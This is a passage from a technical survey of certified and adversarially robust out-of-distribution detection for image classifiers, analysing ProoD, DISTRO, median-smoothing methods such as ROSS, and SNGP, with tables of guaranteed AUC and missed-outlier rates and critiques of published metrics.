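Retraining a deployed classifier is often impractical. In a variant called ProoD-S, Meinke and colleagues simply combined the discriminator with a finished outlier exposure classifier. The predicted labels, and therefore the accuracy, stay exactly the same, and the AUC hardly changes. For CIFAR-10 the guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-100 images was 44.7, against 46.1 with semi-joint training. On Restricted ImageNet the difference was larger:

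| Outliers | Guaranteed AUC, ProoD-S | Guaranteed AUC, ProoD |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 50.1 | 57.5 |
| Aircraft | 59.7 | 67.4 |
| Cars | 57.9 | 65.7 |

They also added the discriminator to a classifier adversarially trained for robustness on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 87.35%. Against CIFAR-100 images, the combined model's attacked AUC was 75.6, but its guaranteed AUC was only 14.3. Robust classifiers tend to be less confident on known images, so fewer of their confidence scores on those images exceed a bound computed for a fully confident classifier. The certificate also does not account for the classifier's own robustness on outliers, which is considerable here.

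### No guarantee at a usable threshold

At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of in-distribution images, ProoD's guarantee practically disappears. The table gives missed-outlier rates at a radius of 0.01.

| Known data | Outliers | ProoD, unaltered | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed | Discriminator alone, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 48.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 87.5% |
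| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.1% | 100% | 100% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.0% | 98.7% | 100% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 images | 82.2% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 37.6% | 100% | 100% | 92.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 18.5% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 63.7% |

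ProoD's guaranteed rate was 99.9% or 100% on every outlier collection in this test, including smoothed noise. Better proofs would not help, because the attacks did almost as much damage as the certificates allow. Attacks on outlier exposure reached rates of 99.0% to 100% for CIFAR-10, so at this threshold an attacker defeats ProoD about as reliably as a detector with no protection. Retrained GOOD80 also has a guaranteed rate of 100%, but the attacks reached only 84.8% on CIFAR-100 images and 24.7% on classrooms, so its true worst case may be much better than its guarantee.

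To see how this fits with a guaranteed AUC of 46 or more, suppose that 90 of 100 photographs of known vehicles are clear and 10 are blurred. The discriminator gives all of them p(i|x) = 0.8, but the classifier is 99% confident on the clear ones and only 40% on the blurred ones. The certified maximum of p(i|x) for every harvester is 0.2. For simplicity, assume the classifier's outputs are the same with and without the shift.

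| Photograph | Confidence used in the mixture | Final value, Δ = 0 | Final value, Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tank | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Blurred tank | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Harvester (certified bound) | 1 (assumed worst case) | 0.28 | 0.85 |

With Δ = 3, the 90 clear photographs score above the harvesters' bound and the 10 blurred ones don't, so the guaranteed AUC is 90. But a threshold that accepts 95 of the 100 photographs must accept some blurred ones, so it can't exceed 0.40. Every harvester's bound is above that, so the guaranteed missed-outlier rate is 100%. Without the shift, the threshold would be 0.34, and the certificate would guarantee that the system rejects every harvester.

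The AUC gives credit for every known image above the bound, while the threshold depends on the known images with the lowest confidence. Let G be the guaranteed AUC as a fraction and m the guaranteed missed-outlier rate. Fewer than 95% of known images lie strictly above the threshold, so a missed outlier adds at most 0.95 to the average that makes up G. Any other outlier adds at most 1. Hence

$$G \le 0.95\,m + (1-m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le \frac{1-G}{0.05}.$$

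A guaranteed AUC of 95 or less therefore ensures nothing at this threshold. ProoD's highest value on any outlier collection at a radius of 0.01 was 82.2. The guaranteed AUC is also the percentage of in-distribution images accepted, on average over the outliers, when the threshold is just high enough to certify the rejection of a given outlier. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, only about 46% of CIFAR-10 images would be accepted.

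Meinke and colleagues report these rates and conclude that no current method can give nontrivial bounds on them. That conclusion is too broad if it includes easier datasets. GOOD100's house-number classifier had a guaranteed AUC of 98.1 against CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.03, so its guaranteed missed-outlier rate can be at most about 38%.

The discriminator alone also has a nontrivial guarantee, but it misses 51% to 59% of Restricted ImageNet's natural outliers even without an attack. A system could threshold the discriminator and classifier scores separately and reject an image if either score is too low. This rule would keep part of the discriminator's guarantee, but each threshold would have to be somewhat looser to limit false alarms. Meinke and colleagues did not test such a rule.

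Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) tested ProoD again in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. For the published models, the guaranteed missed-outlier rate averaged 100% on both CIFAR datasets. These models include a CIFAR-100 model with Δ = 1, so a large shift is not the only cause. When they retrained ProoD on 50,000 images from OpenImages, the average fell to 91.9% for CIFAR-10, though that average includes two kinds of synthetic noise, and stayed at 100% for CIFAR-100.

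### Is it "almost for free"?

The title of Meinke and colleagues' paper describes the guarantees as "(Almost) for Free", and the results support this for clean accuracy. Over five CIFAR-10 runs, ProoD averaged 95.60% accuracy and an AUC of 96.0 against CIFAR-100 images, compared with 95.56% and 96.1 for outlier exposure. The discriminator adds less than a third to the classifier's memory use. It took about 16 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with a little over four for the classifier, although Meinke and colleagues say a tenth of the epochs would have been enough.

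The loss in ordinary detection is less uniform. With 80 Million Tiny Images as training outliers and CIFAR-100 as the known data, ProoD's AUC against CIFAR-10 images was 80.5, while outlier exposure reached 83.9. The losses are also small partly because Meinke and colleagues chose values of the shift Δ that preserved ordinary detection and accepted whatever guarantee was left.

ProoD guarantees that many known images receive higher confidence than any slightly altered version of a given outlier. Outlier exposure cannot guarantee this. However, ProoD does not guarantee that a system accepting 95% of known vehicles will reject an altered harvester, and the attacks show that such a system usually accepts it.

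ProoD also does not protect classification of the known classes. When Franco and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 test images by up to 2/255 per pixel value, the published ProoD model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 2.7%, and an ordinary classifier's fell to 2.2%.

### Dependence on the training outliers

ProoD needs a suitable collection of outliers twice, once for the discriminator and once for the classifier. The concern that a reviewer of Bitterwolf and colleagues raised about new kinds of outlier therefore applies here too. Changing the collection changed the results considerably for CIFAR-10:

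| Test outliers | Measure | Trained on OpenImages | Trained on Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | AUC | 89.8 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | Guaranteed AUC | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| Smoothed noise | AUC | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Smoothed noise | Guaranteed AUC | 38.2 | 55.8 |

Both CIFAR datasets come from Tiny Images, which probably explains why that collection was better preparation for telling one from the other.

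The discriminator can also be wrong about an entire kind of outlier. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and OpenImages as training outliers, its AUC on smoothed noise was 29.6, meaning that in about 70% of pairs it gave the noise a higher in-distribution probability than the CIFAR-100 image. Adding the classifier corrected this on unaltered noise, where ProoD's AUC was 98.9. But the certificate relies on the discriminator alone, so the guaranteed AUC was 9.0.

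Franco and colleagues list this reliance on external data among ProoD's practical limitations, along with IBP's poor scaling to larger models. Scaling is less of a problem than it was for GOOD, because IBP is applied only to the small discriminator. IBP also limits the certificate to ℓ∞ balls, and Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that other perturbation sets would need a different method.

### Work since ProoD

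The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) found limited research on provable guarantees for robust detection and no standard way to test robust detectors. ProoD's closest successor is still DISTRO, the 2023 system by Franco and colleagues, which keeps the discriminator and places a denoiser in front of the classifier. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have replaced the discriminator with one that gives a useful guarantee at a fixed threshold on photographs. Stoica and colleagues need no outliers for training because they add median smoothing to already trained classifiers, but their main evidence is robustness under attack.

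IBP, which ProoD uses for certification, has been at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The newer training methods that improved certificates for known classes might also improve a discriminator. That would be more useful than tighter proofs, because ProoD's discriminator confuses too many known images with outliers even when the images are unaltered.

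A provable bound may not hold for a deployed network, because the hardware rounds each result and may add numbers in a different order from the verifier. Interval bounds that allow for rounding do contain the exact mathematical output. But *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that if the hardware can use any valid order of additions, there is some order and input for which the interval misses part of the range of possible outputs. Rounding errors are normally tiny compared with the difference between a bound of 0.28 and one of 0.85, so they matter mainly for images very close to a threshold.

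Other recent guarantees cover different risks. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) uses a statistical test of how far an input's features are from those of its nearest training example. The test is guaranteed to detect adversarial examples only if the alteration exceeds a minimum size, whereas ProoD's certificate covers alterations up to a maximum size. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* guarantees only a limit on false alarms. It also proves that any method without labels will miss outliers that closely resemble rare in-distribution inputs.

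Zhang et al. (2025), in *Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations*, present Vood, a verifier that needs only a detector's outputs and works with many kinds of detectors. Vood estimates how quickly the detector's score can change, adds a safety factor to that estimate, and searches the possible alterations for the worst case. Its guarantee therefore depends on the estimate, whereas IBP derives its bounds from the weights.

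*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) comes closer to what an operator would want, because it certifies whole regions of the input space instead of a ball around each outlier. Its tool, PREMAP2, computes an inner and an outer approximation of the region that a network accepts as known. The network is certain to accept every input inside the inner approximation and to reject every input outside the outer one. In the test, the inner approximation was about 0.9 times the size of the true region and took 6.9 seconds to compute, while the outer one was about 1.1 times the size and took 2.9 seconds. However, the network had only two input values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR image.

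## DISTRO and median smoothing, bounds obtained from random noise

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's output with an average or median over many noisy copies of the input. This limits how fast the output can change regardless of the network's weights, so it also works for networks too large for interval bounds. The certificates hold in ℓ2 balls, with a small probability of error. DISTRO, by Franco and colleagues, adds such a certificate and a denoiser to ProoD. ROSS, a 2026 detector, uses smoothing without a certificate.

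### Why averaging limits change

Let F(x) be a classifier's probability for one class. The smoothed version is

$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[F(x+\delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. An alteration of Euclidean length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so both averages cover mostly the same images. F may jump from 0 to 1 between neighboring images, but it never leaves that range, so the part of the cloud that doesn't overlap can change the average only a little.

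The average can grow fastest when F is 1 on one side of a flat boundary, 0 on the other side, and the alteration heads straight for the boundary. Working out this case gives a bound for every F. If G(x) = p and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le r} G(x+\delta) \le \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The bound applies to each class, so it also applies to the smoothed classifier's confidence. Suppose the highest average probability for the harvester photograph is 0.20 with σ = 0.12. For any alteration of length up to 0.06, the confidence is then at most Φ(−0.84 + 0.5), or 0.37.

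In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. If the average over 10,000 noisy copies is 0.20, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true average is below 0.219, with 99.9% confidence. Using 0.219 instead of 0.20 raises the certificate from 0.37 to 0.39, and there is at most a 0.1% chance that sampling error has made it invalid.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so an operator must use that classifier, which means running the network many times for each photograph. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness. *RRISE* (Robust Radius Inference via a Surrogate Estimator, 2026) attempts to estimate the radius another way.

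The ℓ∞ balls used for GOOD and ProoD are difficult to cover. The smallest ℓ2 ball containing an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01 around a CIFAR image has radius 0.55, which is 4.6 times σ in the example. The harvester's bound at that radius is 0.9999. More noise would lower the bound but also hide more of the picture.

### Medians instead of averages

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) certifies object detectors, whose outputs include box coordinates. Coordinates can vary over a wide range, and the bound for averages gets looser as that range grows. For an output with no upper or lower limit, it gives no guarantee. The paper therefore uses the median over the noisy copies instead of the average.

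Let $h_q(x)$ be the value below which a fraction q of the noisy outputs fall, so that $h_{0.5}$ is the median. Their result is

$$h_{0.5}(x+\delta) \le h_{\bar q}(x), \qquad \bar q = \Phi\Big(\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big), \qquad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_2 < r.$$

For a shift of one noise standard deviation, $\bar q$ is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, so the median after the shift cannot exceed the 84th percentile before it.

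Let c be the 84th percentile of the harvester's noisy scores. The proof applies the bound for averages to a function that equals 1 if a noisy copy's score is at most c and 0 otherwise. This function's average is 0.84. A shift of length σ can lower the average no lower than Φ(1 − 1) = 0.5, so at least half of the shifted scores are still at most c, and so is their median.

The certificate is tight if the noisy scores lie close together. If the harvester's median is 0.22 and its 84th percentile is 0.31, no alteration of length up to σ can raise the median above 0.31. A few noisy copies with extreme scores make no difference. The score can be a logit or any other number.

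Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies per image, with σ = 0.25 and r = 0.36. This makes $\bar q$ about 0.925, which corresponds to the 1,850th of the 2,000 sorted values. Allowing for sampling error at their 99.999% confidence level moves the bound to about the 1,900th value.

Smoothing lowered the YOLOv3 detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 48.7% to 32.0%, and the certified value was 4.2%. An attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues considered the certificate loose.

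They also placed a denoiser in front of the detector, which had not been trained on noisy images. The proof still holds because the denoiser and detector can be treated as a single function applied after the noise. Without the denoiser, average precision fell to 9.5% and the certified value to 0.4%.

### Certifying the decision to reject

Smoothing can also certify a decision at a fixed threshold, which ProoD cannot do at a usable one. A detector accepts or rejects each noisy copy, and the majority decides. By a theorem of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter from 2019, if a share p > 1/2 of the copies leads to rejection, the majority cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

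$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If the detector rejects 90% of noisy copies of the harvester at σ = 0.12, the rejection is guaranteed within a radius of 0.154, apart from sampling error.

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, studied smoothing for Dirichlet-based models, which output a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities rather than a single set. For a clear photograph of a tank, the distribution should concentrate on sets that give "tank" a high probability, while for a harvester it should be spread out. The spread is the score used to detect outliers.

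In the first version of their paper, from October 2020, Kopetzki and colleagues attacked four of these models and found none of them robust. They then certified accept-or-reject decisions by majority vote, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and images of house numbers as outliers. The table shows the share of unaltered images that received a correct, certified decision at σ = 0.5.

| Model | Known images, ordinary training | Outliers, ordinary training | Known images, training with noise | Outliers, training with noise |
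|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 100.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 38.7% |
| PostNet | 0.0% | 100.0% | 65.3% | 73.2% |
| DDNet | 53.0% | 77.6% | 80.5% | 45.1% |
| EvNet | 13.1% | 94.3% | 63.9% | 85.6% |

With ordinary training, PriorNet accepted everything and PostNet rejected everything, probably because the noise pushed nearly all scores to one side of the threshold, which Kopetzki and colleagues had chosen on a validation set. PostNet's certificates for outliers had an average radius of 1.37, but this isn't evidence of good detection, since a detector that always rejects would have an unlimited radius. Training with noise helped, but no model did equally well on known images and outliers.

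The 2021 version instead used median smoothing, which keeps the score and needs no threshold. Kopetzki and colleagues report that it significantly increased robustness, whereas adversarial training had only a minor effect. But these models already performed worse than the best outlier detectors on unaltered inputs, so greater robustness alone would not make them the best choice.

Rejection can also extend the certificates for known inputs. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, derive two radii for a classifier that can abstain. Within the first, the label stays the same and uncertainty stays low. Within the second, the classifier either keeps its label or reports high uncertainty, so an attacker cannot change a confident prediction of "tank" to a confident prediction of "truck". On CIFAR-10,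 the second radius was up to 20.93% larger than the radius for a classifier without rejection. They also report that using uncertainty in a smoothed classifier improves outlier detection.

### DISTRO's denoiser and discriminator

DISTRO keeps ProoD's discriminator and its formula for mixing the classifier with a uniform distribution. Before the image reaches the classifier, DISTRO adds Gaussian noise to it and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise to images. The added noise is meant to mask an attacker's small alteration so that the denoiser removes both.

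If the noisy input is x + δ with standard deviation σ, the denoiser first has to rescale it to match the images it saw in training. For a diffusion model with noise schedule $\alpha_t$, DISTRO picks the step t for which

$$\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t} = \sigma^2$$

and multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. It denoises only once. With repeated steps, the diffusion model would fill in missing details itself and so take over part of the classification. A denoiser trained on the ten known vehicle types could, for example, turn a noisy harvester into something that looks like a tank.

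The discriminator receives the original image, without noise or denoising, and ProoD's ℓ∞ certificate does not depend on any assumptions about the classifier, so the certificate still holds. DISTRO also keeps ProoD's low confidence far from the data.

The denoiser helps most on altered images of known classes, which ProoD does not protect. At a radius of 2/255, the same attacks cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.7% for ProoD but only to 73.3% for DISTRO. At 8/255, DISTRO's accuracy was 27.1%. A denoiser in front of a plain outlier exposure classifier did almost as well (73.0% and 24.1%), so the discriminator contributes little here. Franco and colleagues warn that random noise makes standard attacks less effective, so these figures may be too high.

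### The ℓ2 theorem at σ = 0.12

Franco and colleagues also prove an ℓ2 bound for any smoothed classifier. If the smoothed confidence p is greater than 1/2, then

$$\max_y G(x+\delta)_y \le p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p) \qquad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The proof shows that G changes by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ per unit of distance, then multiplies this rate by the radius to bound the total change. The table compares this bound with the tighter bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) at the same radius.

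| Smoothed confidence p | Radius at σ = 0.12 | DISTRO's bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.003 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.050 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.063 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.154 | 1.92 | 0.99 |

Above about p = 0.66, DISTRO's bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. Much of the looseness comes from the limit on the slope of G, which is twice as large as necessary. Subtracting 1/2 from F leaves the slope of G unchanged but reduces the largest possible absolute value of F from 1 to 1/2, which halves the limit. With this correction, the bound at p = 0.6 would be 0.70.

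The radius is a bigger problem because it depends on p. An outlier with a smoothed confidence of 0.51 has almost no certified region and one with 0.49 has none, though both should be easier to certify than one with a confidence of 0.9. The restriction to p > 1/2 comes from the theorem about labels staying the same, where it makes sense. The tighter bound doesn't need this restriction and works for any radius, as in the example of the harvester with p = 0.20.

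The certified regions are also small. A radius of 0.030 allows a change of one step (1/255) in at most 60 of a CIFAR image's 3,072 pixel values. Franco and colleagues describe their certificate as tighter than those of GOOD and ProoD, but the perturbation sets are too different for a direct comparison.

### What DISTRO's guaranteed AUC measures

Franco and colleagues tested the published models with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. They averaged the results over eight out-of-distribution datasets, two of which are synthetic noise. The ℓ∞ results use a radius of 0.01, and the ℓ2 results use 10,000 noisy copies of each image with σ = 0.12.

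| Model | Clean accuracy | AUC | Attacked AUC, ℓ∞ | Guaranteed AUC, ℓ∞ | Reported guaranteed AUC, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.01% | 94.6 | 24.5 | 0 | 48.86 |
| Outlier exposure | 95.53% | 98.8 | 37.9 | 0 | 46.88 |
| ACET | 91.48% | 97.2 | 93.0 | 0 | 60.21 |
| ATOM | 92.33% | 98.8 | 44.7 | 0 | 97.15 |
| GOOD80 | 90.13% | 93.1 | 78.1 | 57.5 | 36.45 |
| ProoD | 95.46% | 98.7 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 52.36 |
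| DISTRO | 95.47% | 98.7 | 83.2 | 59.5 | 88.97 |

DISTRO's 88.97 is not directly comparable to ProoD's much lower ℓ∞ guarantee, because the two columns measure different things. For the ℓ2 column, Franco and colleagues scored every input, in-distribution or not, by the upper bound from their theorem, except that inputs with p ≤ 1/2, which the theorem does not cover, got a score of 0.

A valid guaranteed AUC needs an upper bound on each outlier's confidence, and zero is not one. The table shows how this affects three photographs, with the tighter bound computed for a radius of 0.03:

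| Photograph | Smoothed confidence | DISTRO's score | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.55 | 0.65 | not needed |
| Harvester A | 0.49 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Harvester B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

DISTRO's metric counts the tank and harvester A as a guaranteed success because 0.65 exceeds 0. But an alteration might raise the harvester's confidence to 0.59, above the tank's 0.55, so there is no guarantee for this pair.

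Scores above zero don't measure robustness either. The theorem's bound always increases with p, and an AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every bound with p would give the same AUC. The reported ℓ2 value is therefore the ordinary AUC of the smoothed classifier on unaltered images, after setting every confidence of 1/2 or less to zero.

ATOM's results also cast doubt on the metric. ATOM has the highest ℓ2 value, 97.15, but its certified accuracy on known images is 0% at the same noise level. Franco and colleagues attribute the 0% to ATOM's extra outlier class, which responds to any slight perturbation.

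The accuracy of 95.47% was measured on single passes through the denoiser and averaged over 100 runs of the test set, so it isn't the smoothed classifier's accuracy either. The smoothed classifier was correct with a certified radius above zero on 82.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at σ = 0.12 and 65.6% at σ = 0.25, compared with 33.9% and 13.5% for ProoD.

Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ columns are not directly comparable, partly because they accepted any positive ℓ2 radius. They suggest requiring a radius of at least √d · ε, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR at ε = 0.01 this is 0.55. With 10,000 copies and their error probability of 0.1%, even unanimous agreement proves a radius of only 0.38 at σ = 0.12, so every input would fail the stricter rule. Reaching 0.55 at this noise level would take about 3.6 million copies that all agree.

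The ℓ2 column also affects the headline result. Franco and colleagues report an average improvement of about 13 points on CIFAR-10 across 13 measures. In the comparison with ProoD, the three ℓ2 measures account for 56% of this gain, and better results under attack account for nearly all the rest.

These results under attack are the best evidence that DISTRO detects outliers more robustly, though they are only upper limits on robustness. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, attacks raised the missed-outlier rate to 34.6% for DISTRO and 86.5% for ProoD. The guaranteed ℓ∞ rate was still 100% for both.

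### The retrained models and an impossible entry

To separate the effects of the methods from those of their network designs, Franco and colleagues retrained them with the same type of classifier and 50,000 outliers from OpenImages. DISTRO's lead over ProoD in attacked AUC on CIFAR-10 shrank from 19 points to 7 (71.7 against 64.6). On CIFAR-100, the lead was under 3 points (51.9 against 49.2), and DISTRO's guaranteed ℓ∞ AUC was lower than ProoD's (29.7 against 37.7).

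In this comparison, the row for the retrained ATOM model on CIFAR-10 gives a guaranteed ℓ∞ AUC of 97.63 and an attacked AUC of 62.79, both for ε = 0.01. The worst-case AUC would have to be at least 97.63 and at most 62.79, so at least one figure is wrong if both refer to the same perturbations.

The missed-outlier rates in the same row confirm the problem. The guaranteed rate is 0.00%, but ATOM missed 8.7% of outliers even without an attack. The worst case cannot be better than that, because the perturbation set includes the unaltered images. The guaranteed figures are probably wrong, especially as the published ATOM model had a guaranteed ℓ∞ AUC of 0, so this row isn't reliable evidence that ATOM has a certificate.

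### ROSS: the median and the spread of scores

Stoica and colleagues use median smoothing in ROSS, which starts from an existing detection score where higher values mean "more likely known". ROSS computes this score on 25 noisy copies of the input. It then takes the median of the 25 scores, $S_{\text{med}}$, and their median absolute deviation, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which is the median distance of the scores from $S_{\text{med}}$.

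The second number is useful if noise changes the scores of outliers more than those of known inputs. A photograph of a harvester and an unclear photograph of a tank might have the same median score, but the harvester's scores might vary more. Some outliers have scores that are low and very stable, so ROSS rewards stability only above a threshold:

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\Big).$$

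$S_{95}$ is the value that 95% of held-out known images exceed, and λ is 0.05. If $S_{95}$ is 0.5 and two photographs each have a median of 0.9, the one with a deviation of 0.02 gets a final score of 0.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.9, and the one with a deviation of 0.2 gets 1.0.

Without an attack, using the spread as well as the median improved AUC only slightly. The table compares ROSS with the median alone for four base scores, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and results averaged over six outlier datasets.

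| Base score | AUC, median alone | AUC, ROSS |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Energy (computed from the logits) | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| GEN (a generalized entropy) | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| fDBD (distance to decision boundaries) | 86.8 | 86.6 |

Stoica and colleagues emphasize the FPR95 instead, which fell from 53.8% to 45.8% for GEN. If this is the missed-outlier rate at a threshold of $S_{95}$, the improvement is puzzling. A final score exceeds $S_{95}$ exactly when the median does, so ROSS and the median alone make the same decisions there. The figures would make more sense as false-alarm rates, which Hendrycks and colleagues also call FPR95.

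The amount of noise controls a trade-off between ordinary detection and robustness. These are the AUCs for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, where the attacks try to make outliers look known:

| Noise σ | No attack | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 55.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 66.7 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 50.5 |

Stoica and colleagues chose σ = 0.1 and call the loss on unaltered inputs minimal, although it is 6.4 points compared with σ = 0.025. The gain under attack is much larger. At 8/255, GEN without smoothing had an AUC of 3.5. The best version, ROSS with fDBD, reached 58.8 on CIFAR-10 and 44.7 on CIFAR-100, compared with 17.9 and 11.0 for fDBD alone. Smoothing makes these detectors far more robust, but at this radius they still perform close to or below chance level.

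ROSS is about equally robust when attacks make known images look like outliers. Its best version had an AUC of 59.1 under such attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PRO, the detector from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead lowers each score by a directed search, which protects mainly against this kind of attack. With the same base score, PRO had an AUC of 54.1 under these attacks and 19.6 when the attacks altered outliers.

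The main attacks followed the gradient of the base score instead of ROSS's own score. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS directly by averaging gradients over random noise. This attack was weaker, leaving the AUC about three points higher, but they ran it with only five noisy copies and a radius of 4/255. Gradient-free attacks also failed to reliably degrade ROSS at radii up to 8/255. After the experience with ATOM, tests by other researchers would be more convincing.

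Stoica and colleagues report no certificate for ROSS, but the theorem of Chiang and colleagues could provide one for the median. At a threshold of $S_{95}$, that would be enough to certify ROSS's decision. However, the certified regions would be much smaller than the balls in the attack tests. For a CIFAR image, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, which is 4.3 times ROSS's noise level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A certificate at that radius with 99.9% confidence would need about a million noisy copies. With 25 copies, the highest score bounds the median only within an ℓ2 radius of about 0.12, at 95% confidence.

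ROSS is fast because it uses only 25 copies, which a graphics card can process together. On one card, it took 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for softmax confidence alone.

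## SNGP, a Gaussian process head on a distance-preserving network

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) is a classifier designed to become less confident as inputs get farther from the training data. It replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and limits how much the other layers can distort distances. It doesn't need examples of outliers for training. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020) introduced SNGP, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy et al., 2022) extended the theory and the tests.

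### What a Gaussian process is

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, it treats the function's values at any set of points as jointly normal, here with mean 0 and variance 1. A kernel gives the correlation between the values at two points. SNGP uses the radial basis function kernel,

$$k(h,h') = \exp\Big(-\frac{\|h-h'\|^2}{2}\Big),$$

so values at nearby points are almost equal and values at distant points are almost independent.

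Suppose the function has the value 5 at one observed point. At another point, the expected value is 5k and the variance is 1 − k²:

| Distance from the observed point | Kernel k | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 3.03 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.9999 |

Three units away, the observation has almost no influence, and the process is back to its starting assumptions. With N training points, the mean and variance at a point h are

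$$m(h) = k_*^\top (K+\tau I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(h) = 1 - k_*^\top (K+\tau I)^{-1} k_*.$$

Here y contains the observed values, K contains the kernel values between training points, $k_*$ contains the kernel values between h and each training point, and τ is the noise variance of the observations. The term subtracted from 1 is the reduction in variance due to the training data. When h is far from all training points, every entry of $k_*$ is close to 0, so the mean is close to 0 and the variance is close to 1.

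Engineers have used Gaussian processes since the early 2000s as fast substitutes for computationally demanding simulations. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023), engineers mostly use the predictive variance to decide where to run the next simulation and rarely use it to detect outliers.

A Gaussian process applied directly to photographs would rely on pixel distances, which are a poor guide to content. Exact computation also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training images, or about 10¹⁴ steps for the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. SNGP therefore applies an approximate Gaussian process to a network's features.

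### The minimax argument for distance awareness

Liu and colleagues justify distance awareness with a game between the model and nature. The model chooses class probabilities for every input. For inputs outside the training domain, nature then chooses the labels that maximize the model's expected penalty. The penalty can be the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others).

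Suppose the vehicle classifier gives the harvester 91% for "tank" and 1% for each of the other nine types. If the true label is one of those nine, the penalty is 0.91² + 0.99² + 8 × 0.01² = 1.81. For a uniform prediction, the penalty is 0.90 whatever the true label is, and every other prediction has a higher worst-case penalty. The best overall strategy is therefore to mix the learned probabilities for in-distribution inputs with uniform ones for outliers, weighting each by the probability of that case, as CCU does.

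They conclude that a model needs to estimate how likely an input is to be in-distribution, and that distance awareness is therefore "a necessary condition" for good uncertainty. The first conclusion follows from the game, but the second does not, because ProoD's discriminator estimates the same probability without measuring distance from the training data.

In the game, every outlier also has one of the known labels, although none of those labels fits a harvester. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform answer is too cautious for outliers related to a known class, such as a pickup truck when "truck" is a class.

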